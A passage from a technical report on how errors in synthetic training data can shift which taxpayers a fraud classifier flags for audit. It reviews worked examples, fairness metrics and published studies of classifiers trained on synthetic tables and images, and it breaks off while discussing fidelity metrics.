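An agency that fits one generator to real tax returns goes through only one round, so the most dramatic of these findings do not apply to it. A loop could start if a contractor with only the synthetic file fitted a new generator to it, or if an agency short of new audits added output from the previous year's generator to its training data each year.

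### Fraud written by a designer

The designer of a rule-based simulator can generate as many rare fraud cases as needed, so the simulator doesn't lose them by accident. Its errors come from the designer's beliefs about fraud and from gaps in the published statistics. Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider such simulations typically oversimplified and hard to specify for data with many columns.

Published tables often show how common each trait is but not how often two traits occur together. Suppose 10 per cent of households have business income and 20 per cent claim a certain credit. A simulator that treats the two as independent will give both to 2 per cent of households. If the true figure is 5 per cent, the simulated population has fewer than half as many of these households as it should.

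A learned generator tends to blur the boundary between honest and fraudulent returns, while a simulator tends to make it too sharp. If a designer writes one script for a refund scheme, every simulated offender follows some version of it, but real offenders improvise and make mistakes. If the designer did not think of a small group, its members will have ordinary returns in the simulation, even if their real returns are unusual.

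### Conditional sampling and reweighting

The most direct remedy for a shortage of rare cases is conditional sampling, in which the agency has the generator produce a particular kind of record, such as fraudulent returns from farmers. The agency can produce as many of these records as it wants, but they still derive from the few real cases on file.

Results vary with the generator and the group. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) used several generators, including a Gaussian copula, CTGAN and a version of SMOTE, to balance a dataset by outcome, by protected group or by both. In one test, a classifier trained on the real data gave positive predictions to one sex more often than the other, by about 6 percentage points. After rebalancing, the gap ranged from about 2 to 7 points, depending on the method.

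Fitting a separate generator to each group greatly improved the match for black men and women in the census data. It works less well with strong privacy, because each model is fitted to fewer people and the added noise distorts its output more. At ε = 1, separate AIM models reduced the mismatch for black men only from 8.6 to 8.1 per cent. Classifiers trained on their output also did slightly worse for black people than those trained on a shared model's output.

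Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training, but not the record itself. A standard version gives each combination of group and label the weight P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label). For example, if a group makes up 10 per cent of a file and 2 per cent of all records are fraudulent, the group's fraudulent records would make up 0.2 per cent of the file if group and fraud were unrelated. If their actual share is 0.4 per cent, they get a weight of one half. This can cancel a false link between group and fraud that the generator created, but it also cancels a true one if fraud really is more common in that group. Reweighting can't restore a missing type of case, because there are no records to weight.

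Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested this method on private synthetic data. It reliably narrowed differences in how often groups received a positive prediction, with some loss of accuracy, but it did less to equalise the share of actual positives that the classifier found in each group. In fraud detection, this would mean that groups were flagged at similar rates but offenders in some groups were still more likely to be caught than those in others.

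Panagiotou and colleagues change the labels instead. When their generator reaches the last column, it finds leaves that contribute to a gap between two groups and shifts the odds within them. At a moderate setting, a leaf with 80 per cent positive labels drops to 62 per cent. The method handles one trait with two values and is designed only to equalise rates of positive predictions. In audit data, it would change who counts as a fraudster without any new audit to justify the change.

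In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests, adjusting the classifier's decisions after training often gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. But in their main experiments they tuned these adjustments on real records, which an outside developer given only a synthetic file does not have.

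## How errors in training data change the flag list

A classifier scores a return by comparing how common its features are among fraudulent returns and among honest ones. If a generator's synthetic data makes that comparison wrong for some taxpayers, their scores change, and the classifier may flag other people instead.

### From the generator's error to the score

Let x stand for everything on a return. Then p(x | fraud) is the frequency of such returns among fraudulent ones, p(x | honest) is their frequency among honest ones, and π is the share of all returns that are fraudulent. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that had learned these frequencies perfectly would give the return a score, in log odds of fraud, of

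log [p(x | fraud) / p(x | honest)] + log [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose roofers who report a large loss make up 3 per cent of fraudulent returns and 0.5 per cent of honest ones, and 2 per cent of all returns are fraudulent. The first term is log (0.03/0.005), or 1.79, and the second is log (0.02/0.98), or −3.89. The score is −2.10, which corresponds to an 11 per cent chance of fraud.

If the classifier trains on synthetic records instead, with frequencies q and a fraud share of π′, its score is wrong by

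log [q(x | fraud) / p(x | fraud)] − log [q(x | honest) / p(x | honest)] + log [π′ / (1 − π′)] − log [π / (1 − π)].

If the generator makes these roofers 4.5 per cent of fraudulent returns instead of 3, the first term adds log 1.5, or 0.41, and the estimated chance of fraud rises to 15.5 per cent. If it also makes them 0.75 per cent of honest returns, the second term cancels the first and the score is correct. Real classifiers follow this formula only roughly because they smooth over similar returns, so an error about roofers may also affect plasterers' scores.

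When a developer adds synthetic fraud to real honest returns, only the fraud examples contain the generator's errors, so no matching errors in the honest returns can cancel them. If the developer adds 9,600 synthetic frauds to 200 real ones, 98 per cent of the fraud examples come from the generator. If the generator tends to pair large losses with low wages, the classifier can learn that pairing as a sign of fraud, because the real honest returns don't share the tendency. In a fully synthetic file, the honest records might share it, and much of the error could cancel.

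The size of the error in a return's score doesn't depend on how rare that type of return is. If a generator halves the frequency of a rare fraud, its average error in training barely changes, but the score of every return of that type falls by log 2, or 0.69, which halves the estimated odds of fraud.

### Errors that leave the ranking alone

The last two terms of the formula are the same for every return. If a developer balances a file that is 2 per cent fraudulent so that half its records are fraud, every score rises by 3.89 and the order stays the same. An agency that audits the 300 highest scores would still audit the same people, but one that audits everyone with an estimated chance above 50 per cent would audit far too many, because a return with an average chance of fraud would now have an estimated chance of exactly 50 per cent.

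To undo the change, the agency can multiply the estimated odds by 0.02/0.98, which turns an estimate of 80 per cent into 7.5 per cent. This works only if the added frauds follow the true p(x | fraud). In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction on classifiers trained with SMOTE. Across five public datasets, it left the AUC at 0.863, as it must, but did not make the estimated probabilities more accurate. Liu hypothesises that SMOTE had changed the make-up of the rare class as well as its size.

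Fitting a rising curve from scores to actual outcomes on held-back cases cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.090 to 0.026. But a single rising curve applied to everyone can't move one person above another who used to score higher, so a flag list of fixed length stays essentially the same.

### A small shift in one subgroup

An error that differs between subgroups changes the order of the returns. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns, 10,000 of them from a smaller subgroup. In each subgroup, 2 per cent of returns are fraudulent and the scores follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Each extra point of score multiplies the chance of fraud by e, about 2.7. The agency can audit 1,000 returns, so it flags 900 from the larger subgroup and 100 from the smaller one.

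Suppose the generator produces 244 fraudulent returns for the smaller subgroup instead of the true 200, and gets everything else right. If the classifier can distinguish the subgroups, either directly or through items such as occupation, it scores everyone in the smaller subgroup too high by log(244/200), or about 0.2, and scores the larger subgroup correctly. The table shows the result at three levels of audit capacity.

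| Share of all returns audited | Larger subgroup flagged | Smaller subgroup flagged | Selection rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 1.57% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.091% | 0.177% | 1.93 |

The same error distorts the flag list more when the agency audits fewer people, because a bell curve thins out faster further into the tail. At a cut-off t standard deviations above the mean, an upward shift of 0.2 standard deviations multiplies the density of cases by roughly e^(0.2t). Tax agencies that audit well under 1 per cent of returns are therefore more vulnerable to such errors than a bank that reviews a tenth of its applications.

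With a fixed cut-off, the agency would get some warning, because it would flag 1,067 returns instead of 1,000. The extra frauds raise scores only in the smaller subgroup, so all 67 extra returns would come from there. If the generator had also made 44 too few frauds for the larger subgroup, that subgroup's scores would fall slightly and the total would be about 1,009, leaving almost no warning. With fixed capacity, the original error raises the cut-off slightly and moves 57 audits from the larger subgroup to the smaller one. The list then has 157 returns from the smaller subgroup and 843 from the larger, so the total workload is still 1,000.

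Audit results hardly change either. The 1,000 audits now find 184 frauds, down from about 185. The returns that joined the list had roughly an 11 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and those that left had about 13 per cent, so replacing 57 returns loses less than one fraud. If the agency compared success rates instead, it would find 16 per cent in the smaller subgroup and 19 per cent in the larger, but with only 157 audits in the smaller subgroup, chance alone often produces a gap of 3 points.

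In the example, AUC falls by about 0.0004, from 0.766. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes a measure, xAUC, that would detect the problem. It applies AUC to pairs across groups, separately from pairs within a group. The chance that a fraudulent return from the smaller subgroup outscores an honest one from the larger rises to 0.81, while the chance that a fraudulent return from the larger subgroup outscores an honest one from the smaller falls to 0.72. These changes nearly cancel in the overall AUC, and the ranking within each subgroup does not change.

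Something similar happens with real records when the outcome being predicted changes. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) ranked hospital patients for extra care using models that each predicted a different outcome, such as total cost or number of chronic illnesses. Among the 3 per cent of patients ranked highest, the proportion who were black varied by more than 10 percentage points between models. The share of costs and illnesses that those patients accounted for varied by less than 5 percentage points.

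### Fixed cut-offs can mislead too

When a model's scores change, both the number of people above a fixed cut-off and their order can change. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, separated these effects in trained models run with less precise arithmetic. One was a small language model that flagged patients likely to return to hospital, a task it did badly. With a fixed cut-off, the less precise arithmetic changed 822 of 19,938 decisions. When each version flagged its own top 10 per cent, 232 patients joined the list and 232 left, making 464 changes.

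In another of their tests, a larger language model predicted who had a job. With the cut-off unchanged, switching to arithmetic that takes less compute raised the share of people the model selected from 45 to 54 per cent and cut the gap between the sexes from 5.7 to 4.2 points. When the cut-off was adjusted so that the model selected as many people as before, the gap was 5.4 points, close enough to 5.7 that the difference could be due to chance. Anyone comparing a classifier trained on synthetic data with one trained on real data could likewise mistake a change in how many people score above the cut-off for a fairer ranking.

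### Fraud hidden by blurring

A generator's errors can also make a subgroup's fraudulent returns less likely to be flagged. Suppose the generator gets the smaller subgroup's numbers right but adds random noise to its records, with a quarter of the variance of the real scores. Honest and fraudulent returns from that subgroup now overlap more in the training file, so the classifier learns to give the evidence less weight. It moves each member's score a fifth of the way towards the point where the evidence favours neither fraud nor honesty.

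In the example, that point lies half a standard deviation above the average. The subgroup's average score therefore rises slightly, but far fewer of its members get top scores. At 1 per cent capacity, the agency flags 30 of them instead of 100, and the selection rate ratio is 0.28. It catches 8 of the subgroup's 200 frauds, down from about 18. The total number of frauds caught across both subgroups drops only from 185 to 183, because the freed audits go to the larger subgroup.

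About 27 per cent of the remaining audits in the smaller subgroup find fraud, compared with 18 per cent in the larger one, because only the most blatant cases in the smaller subgroup still reach the cut-off. An agency that judged its selection by the no-change rate might conclude that it targets the smaller subgroup well, when the lower rate there is a sign that it audits too few of the subgroup's members.

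The direction of the effect depends on the cut-off. If the agency in the example could audit more than 31 per cent of returns, the cut-off would fall below the neutral point, and the same blurring would lead it to flag too many of the smaller subgroup.

### Biases planted in real bank data

These examples assume that the data follow bell curves and that the classifier learns exactly what the data contain. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) ran tests with messier data and ordinary software. They used more than 500,000 real online applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent. They used the first six months of data for training and the last two for testing.

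The researchers added an artificial column that put each applicant in group A or group B, and controlled how group membership related to fraud. They made ten versions of the data for each kind of bias and trained six types of algorithm on every version, each with 50 settings. To compare the best models, they set the cut-off to flag 5 per cent of honest applicants. Because fraud was so rare, this is close to having a fixed capacity to audit 5 or 6 per cent of all applicants.

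When one group really did have more fraud, its honest members faced more false alarms and its fraudsters were more likely to be caught. An identity that the paper takes from earlier work shows why. In any group with a fraud rate of p,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of fraud caught.

If precision and the share of fraud caught are equal in two groups, a group with a 2 per cent fraud rate will have roughly twice the false positive rate of a group with a 1 per cent fraud rate. A good classifier trained on good data can therefore produce unequal false positive rates, so a disparity alone does not show that the data generator is faulty. In this setting, hiding the group column from the classifier or equalising the groups' fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the errors.

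Those remedies failed when the two groups had equal fraud rates but different kinds of evidence. The team added two more columns that separated fraudulent from honest applicants well in group B but hardly at all in group A. More honest applicants were flagged and more fraudsters were missed in group A than in group B. Equalising fraud rates could not help because they were already equal, and hiding the group column widened the gap in false alarms.

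That result matches the blurring example on missed fraud but not on honest people, who escaped audits in the example. This is probably because the extra columns gave such strong evidence of honesty in group B that few of its honest applicants came near the cut-off, so most of the false alarms were in group A. A generator that blurs a subgroup's records will usually hide some of the subgroup's fraud, but it may raise or lower the audit risk for honest members.

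Pombal and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to simulating a faulty generator. They relabelled honest members of group A as fraudsters in the training data until the group appeared to have twice the fraud rate of group B, although the true rates were equal, and they left the test data correct. The resulting classifiers flagged honest members of group A more often than honest members of group B. A generator that attached too many fraud labels to one subgroup would be expected to have the same effect.

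They also ran the reverse test, in which Group A really had twice as much fraud. They relabelled some of Group A's fraudsters as honest until the groups' fraud rates in the training data matched. The classifier's error rates for the two groups then tended to be equal. Mistakes in the training data can therefore make a classifier look fairer, so a fairness test can miss them.

The results also depended on the algorithm. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave the most even results under most of the biases, but the most uneven and unstable results when the groups differed in their evidence. An agency therefore can't assume that an algorithm that handles one generator's errors well will also handle another's.

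### Systematic shift and ordinary turnover

Flag lists also change for reasons other than errors in the data. Training starts from random weights and takes records in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network on the same data with a new seed, between 3.4 and 8.0 per cent of its decisions changed, depending on the task. The highest figure was for hospital readmissions, where the rule was meant to flag about a tenth of patients. If as many patients joined the list as left it, roughly 40 per cent of the names changed.

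Models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that, across eight datasets, between 4 and 53 per cent of people could get a different prediction from a model whose accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the best model's. In one dataset on violent reoffending, this applied to 73 per cent of African-Americans and 37 per cent of white people, so even arbitrary changes in predictions may mainly affect one group.

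Standard measures of this disagreement count a model as different even when the only difference is that it selects more people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore defined a measure for when the number of people selected is fixed, which is the share of a list that at least one nearly optimal model would drop. In their hospital data, this share was only about 1 to 2 per cent for linear models of a single outcome.

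Other methods give much higher figures. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) ranked unemployed people in Switzerland for places on support programmes. They trained 11 models of each type on random halves of the training data and used each model to select the top 25 per cent. The models disagreed on 14 per cent of the places with logistic regression, 32 per cent with random forests and 74 per cent with single decision trees. The difference from the hospital result is due partly to more flexible models and partly to the changing training data.

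That second cause applies directly to synthetic data, since every new file from a generator is a new training set. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024) tested SMOTE and three other ways of balancing rare and common classes on 20 datasets. All four tended to increase conflicts between models of similar accuracy, and partial balancing did not help.

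Models with similar group fairness can still select different people. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes 1,000 credit models that differed only in their random seeds. Six of them met a requirement for both accuracy and group fairness, yet the outcome for many of the 200 people in the test depended on which of the six the lender picked.

Turnover on this scale can easily hide a systematic shift. In the two-subgroup example, the generator's error replaced 57 names out of 1,000, while retraining a random forest might replace 300. Someone who only counted the changed names would conclude that the synthetic data made little difference.

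The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 300 names left the list at random and 300 others replaced them, the smaller subgroup's count would typically move by about 7 from its usual 100. A rise of 57 would stand out.

Zhang and Chu recorded a real case of such a one-way shift. On one Apple chip, the default arithmetic dropped digits instead of rounding them, which raised a neural network's scores near the cut-off, slightly more for men than for women. Only 31 of 75,763 decisions changed, all in the same direction, and 27 of the 31 people were men. When the researchers recalculated the scores with the same average increase for both sexes, decisions changed for 16 men and 7 women.

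The figure of 7 for random turnover is optimistic because it treats each swap as independent, while retraining can raise or lower the scores of a whole subgroup together. In Zhang and Chu's experiment, a new seed changed gaps between groups by as much as 5.9 percentage points. Pombal and colleagues saw the same problem when they assigned group membership at random. Their models were fair on average, but when one group made up 1 per cent of applicants, some versions of the data produced large disparities against one group or the other.

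Comparing one model trained on real data with one trained on synthetic data can't show whether the flag list changed by chance or because of the generator. With several seeds and several synthetic files, the random changes tend to average out, leaving the shift caused by the generator. But more seeds will not remove the chance errors in the original real sample, because every generator fitted to that sample inherits them.

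## What experiments with synthetic-trained classifiers have found

Researchers can test synthetic training data by training one classifier on it and another on real data, then testing both on the same real cases. Training on synthetic data and testing on real data is called TSTR. The published results cover bank fraud, census incomes, hospital records and medical scans, but not tax audits. Classifiers trained on synthetic tables mostly do worse than those trained on real ones. The loss ranges from about 0.01 in AUC to complete failure, and it is usually larger for some groups than for others. In some tests with medical images, however, synthetic data greatly improved results for the worst-served patients.

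### Fraud caught and missed at banks

Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, introduced the Bank Account Fraud suite, six synthetic datasets of a million account applications each. They started with real online applications to a large bank, added random noise for privacy and trained 70 versions of CTGAN with different settings. Twenty of the 70 could not reproduce the way applications and fraud varied from month to month. The team judged the others by the share of fraud that a classifier caught when its cut-off flagged 5 per cent of honest applicants. The generator they chose gave these results:

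| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | Real data | 75.4% |
| Synthetic data | Real data | 62.7% |
| Synthetic data | Synthetic data | 56.0% |
| Real data | Synthetic data | 37.2% |

At the same false alarm rate, the classifier trained on synthetic data missed about 37 of every 100 real frauds, compared with 25 for the one trained on real data. The privacy noise seems to explain little of this gap, because a classifier trained on data from what appears to be the same generator without the noise caught only 63.1 per cent of frauds.

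The two columns that correlate most with the fraud label in the real data do so about half as strongly in the synthetic file (0.050 instead of 0.090, and 0.037 instead of 0.089). Most of the other columns correlate slightly more with fraud than they do in the real data. A classifier trained on the synthetic file will tend to rely less on the strongest predictors and more on weak ones, which changes who gets the highest scores.

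The choice of generator mattered more than the switch from real to synthetic data. Classifiers trained on data from the generators that Jesus and colleagues kept caught only 30.9 per cent of real fraud on average, and some did little better than picking applicants at random. The team also warned against using models trained on the suite to detect real fraud.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Task-Oriented Generative Model Selections on Synthetic Data Training*, found similar variation with card payments, of which 0.17 per cent (one in 580) were fraudulent. A Gaussian copula and CopulaGAN, a variant of CTGAN, produced no fraudulent records. A VAE produced one in about 8,400, while 59 per cent of CTGAN's records were fraudulent. A Bayesian network, which models each column as depending on a few others, almost exactly matched the real share when run without privacy noise.

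The team trained nine types of classifier on each usable file. Six of them had a higher AUC when trained on CTGAN's data than on the real data, but all six had a higher average precision when trained on the real data. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each fraud in the ranking, so mistakes near the top count most. For these six, an agency that chose its training data by AUC would therefore have picked the file that led to fewer frauds at the top of the list.

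The classifiers trained on CTGAN's data also had almost no precision at their usual cut-off. This is less worrying, because CTGAN's excess of fraud multiplies everyone's estimated odds by about 850, which doesn't change who is on a flag list of fixed length. The fall in average precision is more serious, because average precision depends only on how the cases are ranked.

The test may have favoured the synthetic data. Cheng and colleagues fitted the generators to all the payments before setting aside 30 per cent of them for testing, so the synthetic files could contain information about the test cases. They also added synthetic records to the full real training set, in amounts from 10 to 50 per cent of its size. CTGAN's records again raised AUC and lowered precision, and the VAE's made little difference.

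Neither study compared groups of real customers. Most of the columns in the card data are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original columns, so nobody could tell from them which customers the classifier flagged. Both studies are also a few years old, and an agency using a newer generator might lose less.

### Which groups bear the loss

The Bank Account Fraud suite does include age. The most accurate models trained and tested on its main dataset flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as honest younger ones. Older applicants had about twice the fraud rate in both the real and the synthetic data, which, as the previous section showed, could alone explain a ratio of about two. The rest could come from the generator or from a difference already in the bank's records. Jesus and colleagues gave no matching figure for the real data, so their results don't show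 which explanation is right.

*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty. The researchers trained and tested their models on two simulated sets of card payments, so the gaps they found between men and women may reflect only the simulators. With five false alarms for every fraud caught, the models caught nearly equal shares of fraud against men and women. Gaps appeared when the researchers set a stricter cut-off for each sex. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an error distorts short flag lists more than long ones. Removing the gender column did not help, probably because other columns indicated gender.

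Andrey and colleagues did test on real people. They trained classifiers on synthetic versions of the US census survey data described earlier to predict whether a person had a high income, then compared each classifier's AUC with that of one trained on real data. The table shows the loss in AUC, in hundredths, for generators without privacy noise, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
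|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| AIM, one model per group | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| MST, one model per group | 7.3 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 11.4 |

The loss was usually larger for black people across generators. With a single AIM model, it was small for everyone but twice as large for black women as for white men. With a single MST model, however, the loss was largest for white women.

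The last row shows that fitting a separate MST model to each group doubled the loss of AUC for black men, even though it had more than halved the mismatch between their real and synthetic data. The researchers suggest that the separate models missed information that the shared model captured and the classifier needed. An agency that chose the version with the most realistic records would have made its classifier worse for black men.

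These figures describe the ranking within each group. That ranking stays the same when all of a group's scores rise or fall by the same amount, so the figures cannot show which group would make up most of those flagged for audit.

Error rates are closer to what an agency needs to know. In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) compared five generators on two health tables, one on heart attacks and one on diabetes. They drew 150 synthetic files from each generator for each table, trained three types of classifier on them, and tested the classifiers on records not used to train the generators.

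Some generators failed to preserve the patterns a classifier needs to predict the outcome. On the diabetes table, a random forest trained on the original records had an AUC of 0.951. The AUC was 0.947 with BayesBoost, a Bayesian network method that adds extra records for people whose outcomes are hard to predict, and 0.900 with a VAE. With CTGAN it was 0.500, no better than chance, even though CTGAN reproduced the sizes of the ethnic groups fairly well. The researchers used default settings for the neural generators, and the bank study shows how much tuning can matter, so this result is not a fair measure of the best CTGAN can do.

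In the heart table, the damage was hard to see from accuracy alone. The researchers compared each ethnic group with Asian patients, the smallest group. For the random forest, accuracy for black patients and patients classed as "other" stayed within about 9 per cent of accuracy for Asian patients under every generator. The "equalised odds" ratio, which summarises how the classifier treats people with and without the illness, changed much more. For black patients, it rose from 1.11 with the original data to between 1.44 and 1.89 with synthetic data. For the "other" group, it fell from 0.98 to between 0.37 and 0.73. The ratio alone can't show whether a group had more false alarms, more missed illness or both.

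One result suggests that a classifier can treat a group fairly even if the group is missing from its training file. In the example diabetes file that Alattal and colleagues inspected, the VAE had generated no Asian patients, yet it preserved equalised odds best of the five generators. This can happen if the illness looks much the same in the missing group as in everyone else. An agency could not assume the same of fraud, because a small group may have its own kinds of income and ways of hiding it.

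The heart table itself came from a synthetic version of British medical records. A random forest trained on BayesBoost's output had an AUC of 0.896, against 0.884 for one trained on the table. Adding the extra records may have helped, or BayesBoost may be good at imitating records that another program had already simplified.

### Tables written by language models

A language model can turn a few dozen examples into thousands of new rows, which is tempting for an agency with few audits to learn from. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely four open-weight models copied the examples they received. When the researchers changed the share of examples describing black people, the share in the generated rows changed in proportion. Giving the models more examples made them copy the examples more closely.

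The models also copied links between columns. When the researchers raised the share of women with high incomes in the examples, the share also rose among the women the model generated and stayed almost the same among the men. In another test, the researchers raised the incomes of black women and white men in the examples and lowered those of white women and black men. The model reproduced this pattern, even though it largely cancels out in the totals for each sex and each race.

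The team then trained classifiers on rows generated from deliberately skewed examples and tested them on data from real people. The gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions could widen while F1, a score that combines precision and recall (the share of true cases caught), hardly changed. These tests show that a skewed sample can have this effect, but they don't measure how skewed samples usually are. Still, if a model's examples were 80 audits from one district office, or from one crackdown on builders, they could easily misrepresent who cheats.

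A model can also write synthetic data that nearly removes the gap but makes the classifier less accurate. *FairTabGen* (Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o 200 real hospital records and asked it to write new ones that met fairness requirements. The new records were used to train a classifier to predict which patients would stay longer than four days. On real patients, the difference between black and white patients in the rate of positive predictions fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.1, but AUC fell from 0.851 to 0.644. Selecting patients at random would also treat the two groups equally, so the smaller gap is partly a sign that the classifier had become worse at telling patients apart. GPT-4o had also raised the black share of the records from 18 to 49 per cent, so it is hard to tell how much that change contributed to either result.

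The same study included DECAF, a generator that models cause and effect between columns. A classifier trained on its data kept an AUC of 0.816, and the gap between groups fell to 1.2 points. However, individual predictions depended more directly on race. When Nagesh and colleagues switched a patient's recorded race and left everything else the same, the prediction changed more than twice as much on average as with the classifier trained on real data.

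### When synthetic data helped the worst-served group

The strongest favourable result comes from chest scans. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 and compared their performance across ten groups defined by sex and age. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to produce scans for a chosen sex, age group and diagnosis. They then generated 40,000 images, with equal numbers for each combination. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing.

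| Training images | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 balanced synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Training on a mix of a few real images and many synthetic ones gave poor results, but training on the synthetic images first and then adjusting the classifier on real ones tripled the worst group's score. The balance of the images also mattered. When the synthetic images had the same mix of ages and sexes as the real ones, the classifier did worse than one trained on real data alone, no matter how many real images the researchers used for the final adjustment.

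The result is impressive, but it drew on far more than 585 real images. Ibrahim and colleagues had adapted the generator using another 62,829 labelled real scans, more than the real-only classifier received. Those scans also appear to have served as the test set, which would inflate the scores of every method that used synthetic images. Adapting the generator on these scans can't explain the whole gain, because the unbalanced images from the same generator did not help.

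Earlier work with chest X-rays found similar results. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training classifiers on synthetic X-rays first improved results for every demographic group on every dataset where the researchers compared groups. This approach also narrowed the differences between groups in how often the classifiers labeled sick patients as healthy, an error much like missing a fraud. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest differences.

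Tax and bank records lack some of the advantages of images. Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous number of ordinary pictures before it was given chest scans, and the COVID-19 classifier also started from a model trained on everyday photographs. There is no equally useful source of general knowledge about the columns of a tax return. Signs of lung disease also look broadly similar in men and women, so a generator can use what it learns from common patients to draw rare ones. But a waiter who hides tips and a landlord who invents repairs leave different traces, so a generator can learn little about one from a thousand examples of the other.

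The training order is easier to adopt. The World Bank's prototype for Georgia also trained on synthetic records first and real ones afterwards, and the scan results are some evidence that this works better than mixing them. They are also a reason to compare balanced synthetic records with records that copy the real population. The evidence that balancing helps is weaker for tables. BayesBoost, which nearly doubled the size of some minority groups, preserved accuracy well and kept precision fairly even between ethnic groups, but it still produced large differences in equalised odds in the heart table.

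### Agreement and gaps

These studies all indicate that synthetic data shouldn't be approved or rejected as a single category, because two generators given the same real records can produce a nearly perfect training file and a useless one. They also indicate that a good average result can hide harm to a group, although which group is harmed depends on the generator, the classifier and the data. The table shows how close each study came to measuring a flag list.

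| Study | Compared groups on real cases? | Closest measure to a flag list |
|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | No | Fraud caught with 5% of honest applicants flagged |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Average precision |
| Kamalaruban and colleagues | No | Fraud caught at a set ratio of false alarms |
| Andrey and colleagues | Yes | AUC within each group |
| Alattal and colleagues | Yes, for diabetes | Error rates by ethnic group |
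| Recasens and colleagues | Yes | Rate of positive predictions by group |
| Nagesh and colleagues | Yes | Rate of positive predictions by race |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Matthews coefficient by sex and age |
| *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* | Yes | Missed illness by group |

None of these experiments set a fixed number of cases to flag and compared how many people from each group a classifier trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data would select. Several used many repeated runs to get steadier averages, not to separate the generator's effect on who is flagged from the changes that retraining ordinarily causes.

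Most of the comparisons also treat the classifier trained on real data as the standard to match. Bi and colleagues point out that a faithful generator reproduces any bias in its source data. If past auditors concentrated on one group, a classifier trained on a perfect copy of their records would show no loss in these tests and would direct future audits at the same group.

The data for a better experiment already exist. The bank behind the Bank Account Fraud suite has real applications with fraud labels and ages, and Jesus and colleagues have trained classifiers on both the real data and the synthetic data. They could have each classifier flag the same number of real applicants and count how many of the applicants it flagged were over 50.

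## What fidelity metrics measure and what they miss

Until someone runs that comparison, an agency offered a synthetic file has to judge it by other measures, mostly fidelity metrics, which measure how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark of generators, uses 20 quality metrics, ranging from comparisons of single columns to tests of a trained classifier.

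### Single columns

The simplest metrics compare one column at a time. For amounts such as wages, a common metric is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. If F(x) is the share of real records with a value of x or less, and G(x) is the same share of synthetic records, the distance is the largest gap between them, max |F(x) − G(x)|. *Risk In Context* (2025), which tests generators for privacy leaks, subtracts this distance from 1 so that higher scores are better.

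A score near 1 means that about the right share of synthetic taxpayers falls below any given income, but it is a poor guide to the tail. If a generator doubles the income of everyone in the top 1 per cent, F and G differ only above the 99th percentile, where both lie between 0.99 and 1. The distance between them is therefore at most 0.01, and the score is still at least 0.99. With 10,000 records in each file, a standard significance test would not detect a distance below about 0.019.

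Column scores also don't measure the relationships between columns. Shuffling each column of a tax file separately would leave every column score perfect, even though a retired widow's record could now include a childcare credit.

### Pairs of columns

Correlations test some of those links. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, worked with the IRS on a synthetic file of people who do not file tax returns. Bowen, Bryant and colleagues (2020), in *A Synthetic Supplemental Public-Use File of Low-Income Information Return Data*, describe a measure called correlation fit. If Oᵢⱼ is the correlation between columns i and j in the original data and Sᵢⱼ is the correlation in the synthetic data, then

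correlation fit = √[Σ (Sᵢⱼ − Oᵢⱼ)²] / number of pairs.

The file scored 0.0013, where 0 is perfect. Its 17 tax items form 136 pairs. If the formula covers exactly those pairs, the score could mean that every correlation is off by 0.015, or that 135 are perfect and one is off by 0.18.

Even a perfect correlation score reflects only linear relationships between pairs of columns. Suppose two separated parents each have a 50% chance of claiming their child, independently of each other, and a return needs checking unless exactly one parent claims the child. Neither parent's claim is correlated with the need for a check, but the two claims together determine it. A generator could fail to reproduce this rule and still preserve every correlation.

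### Telling real records from synthetic ones

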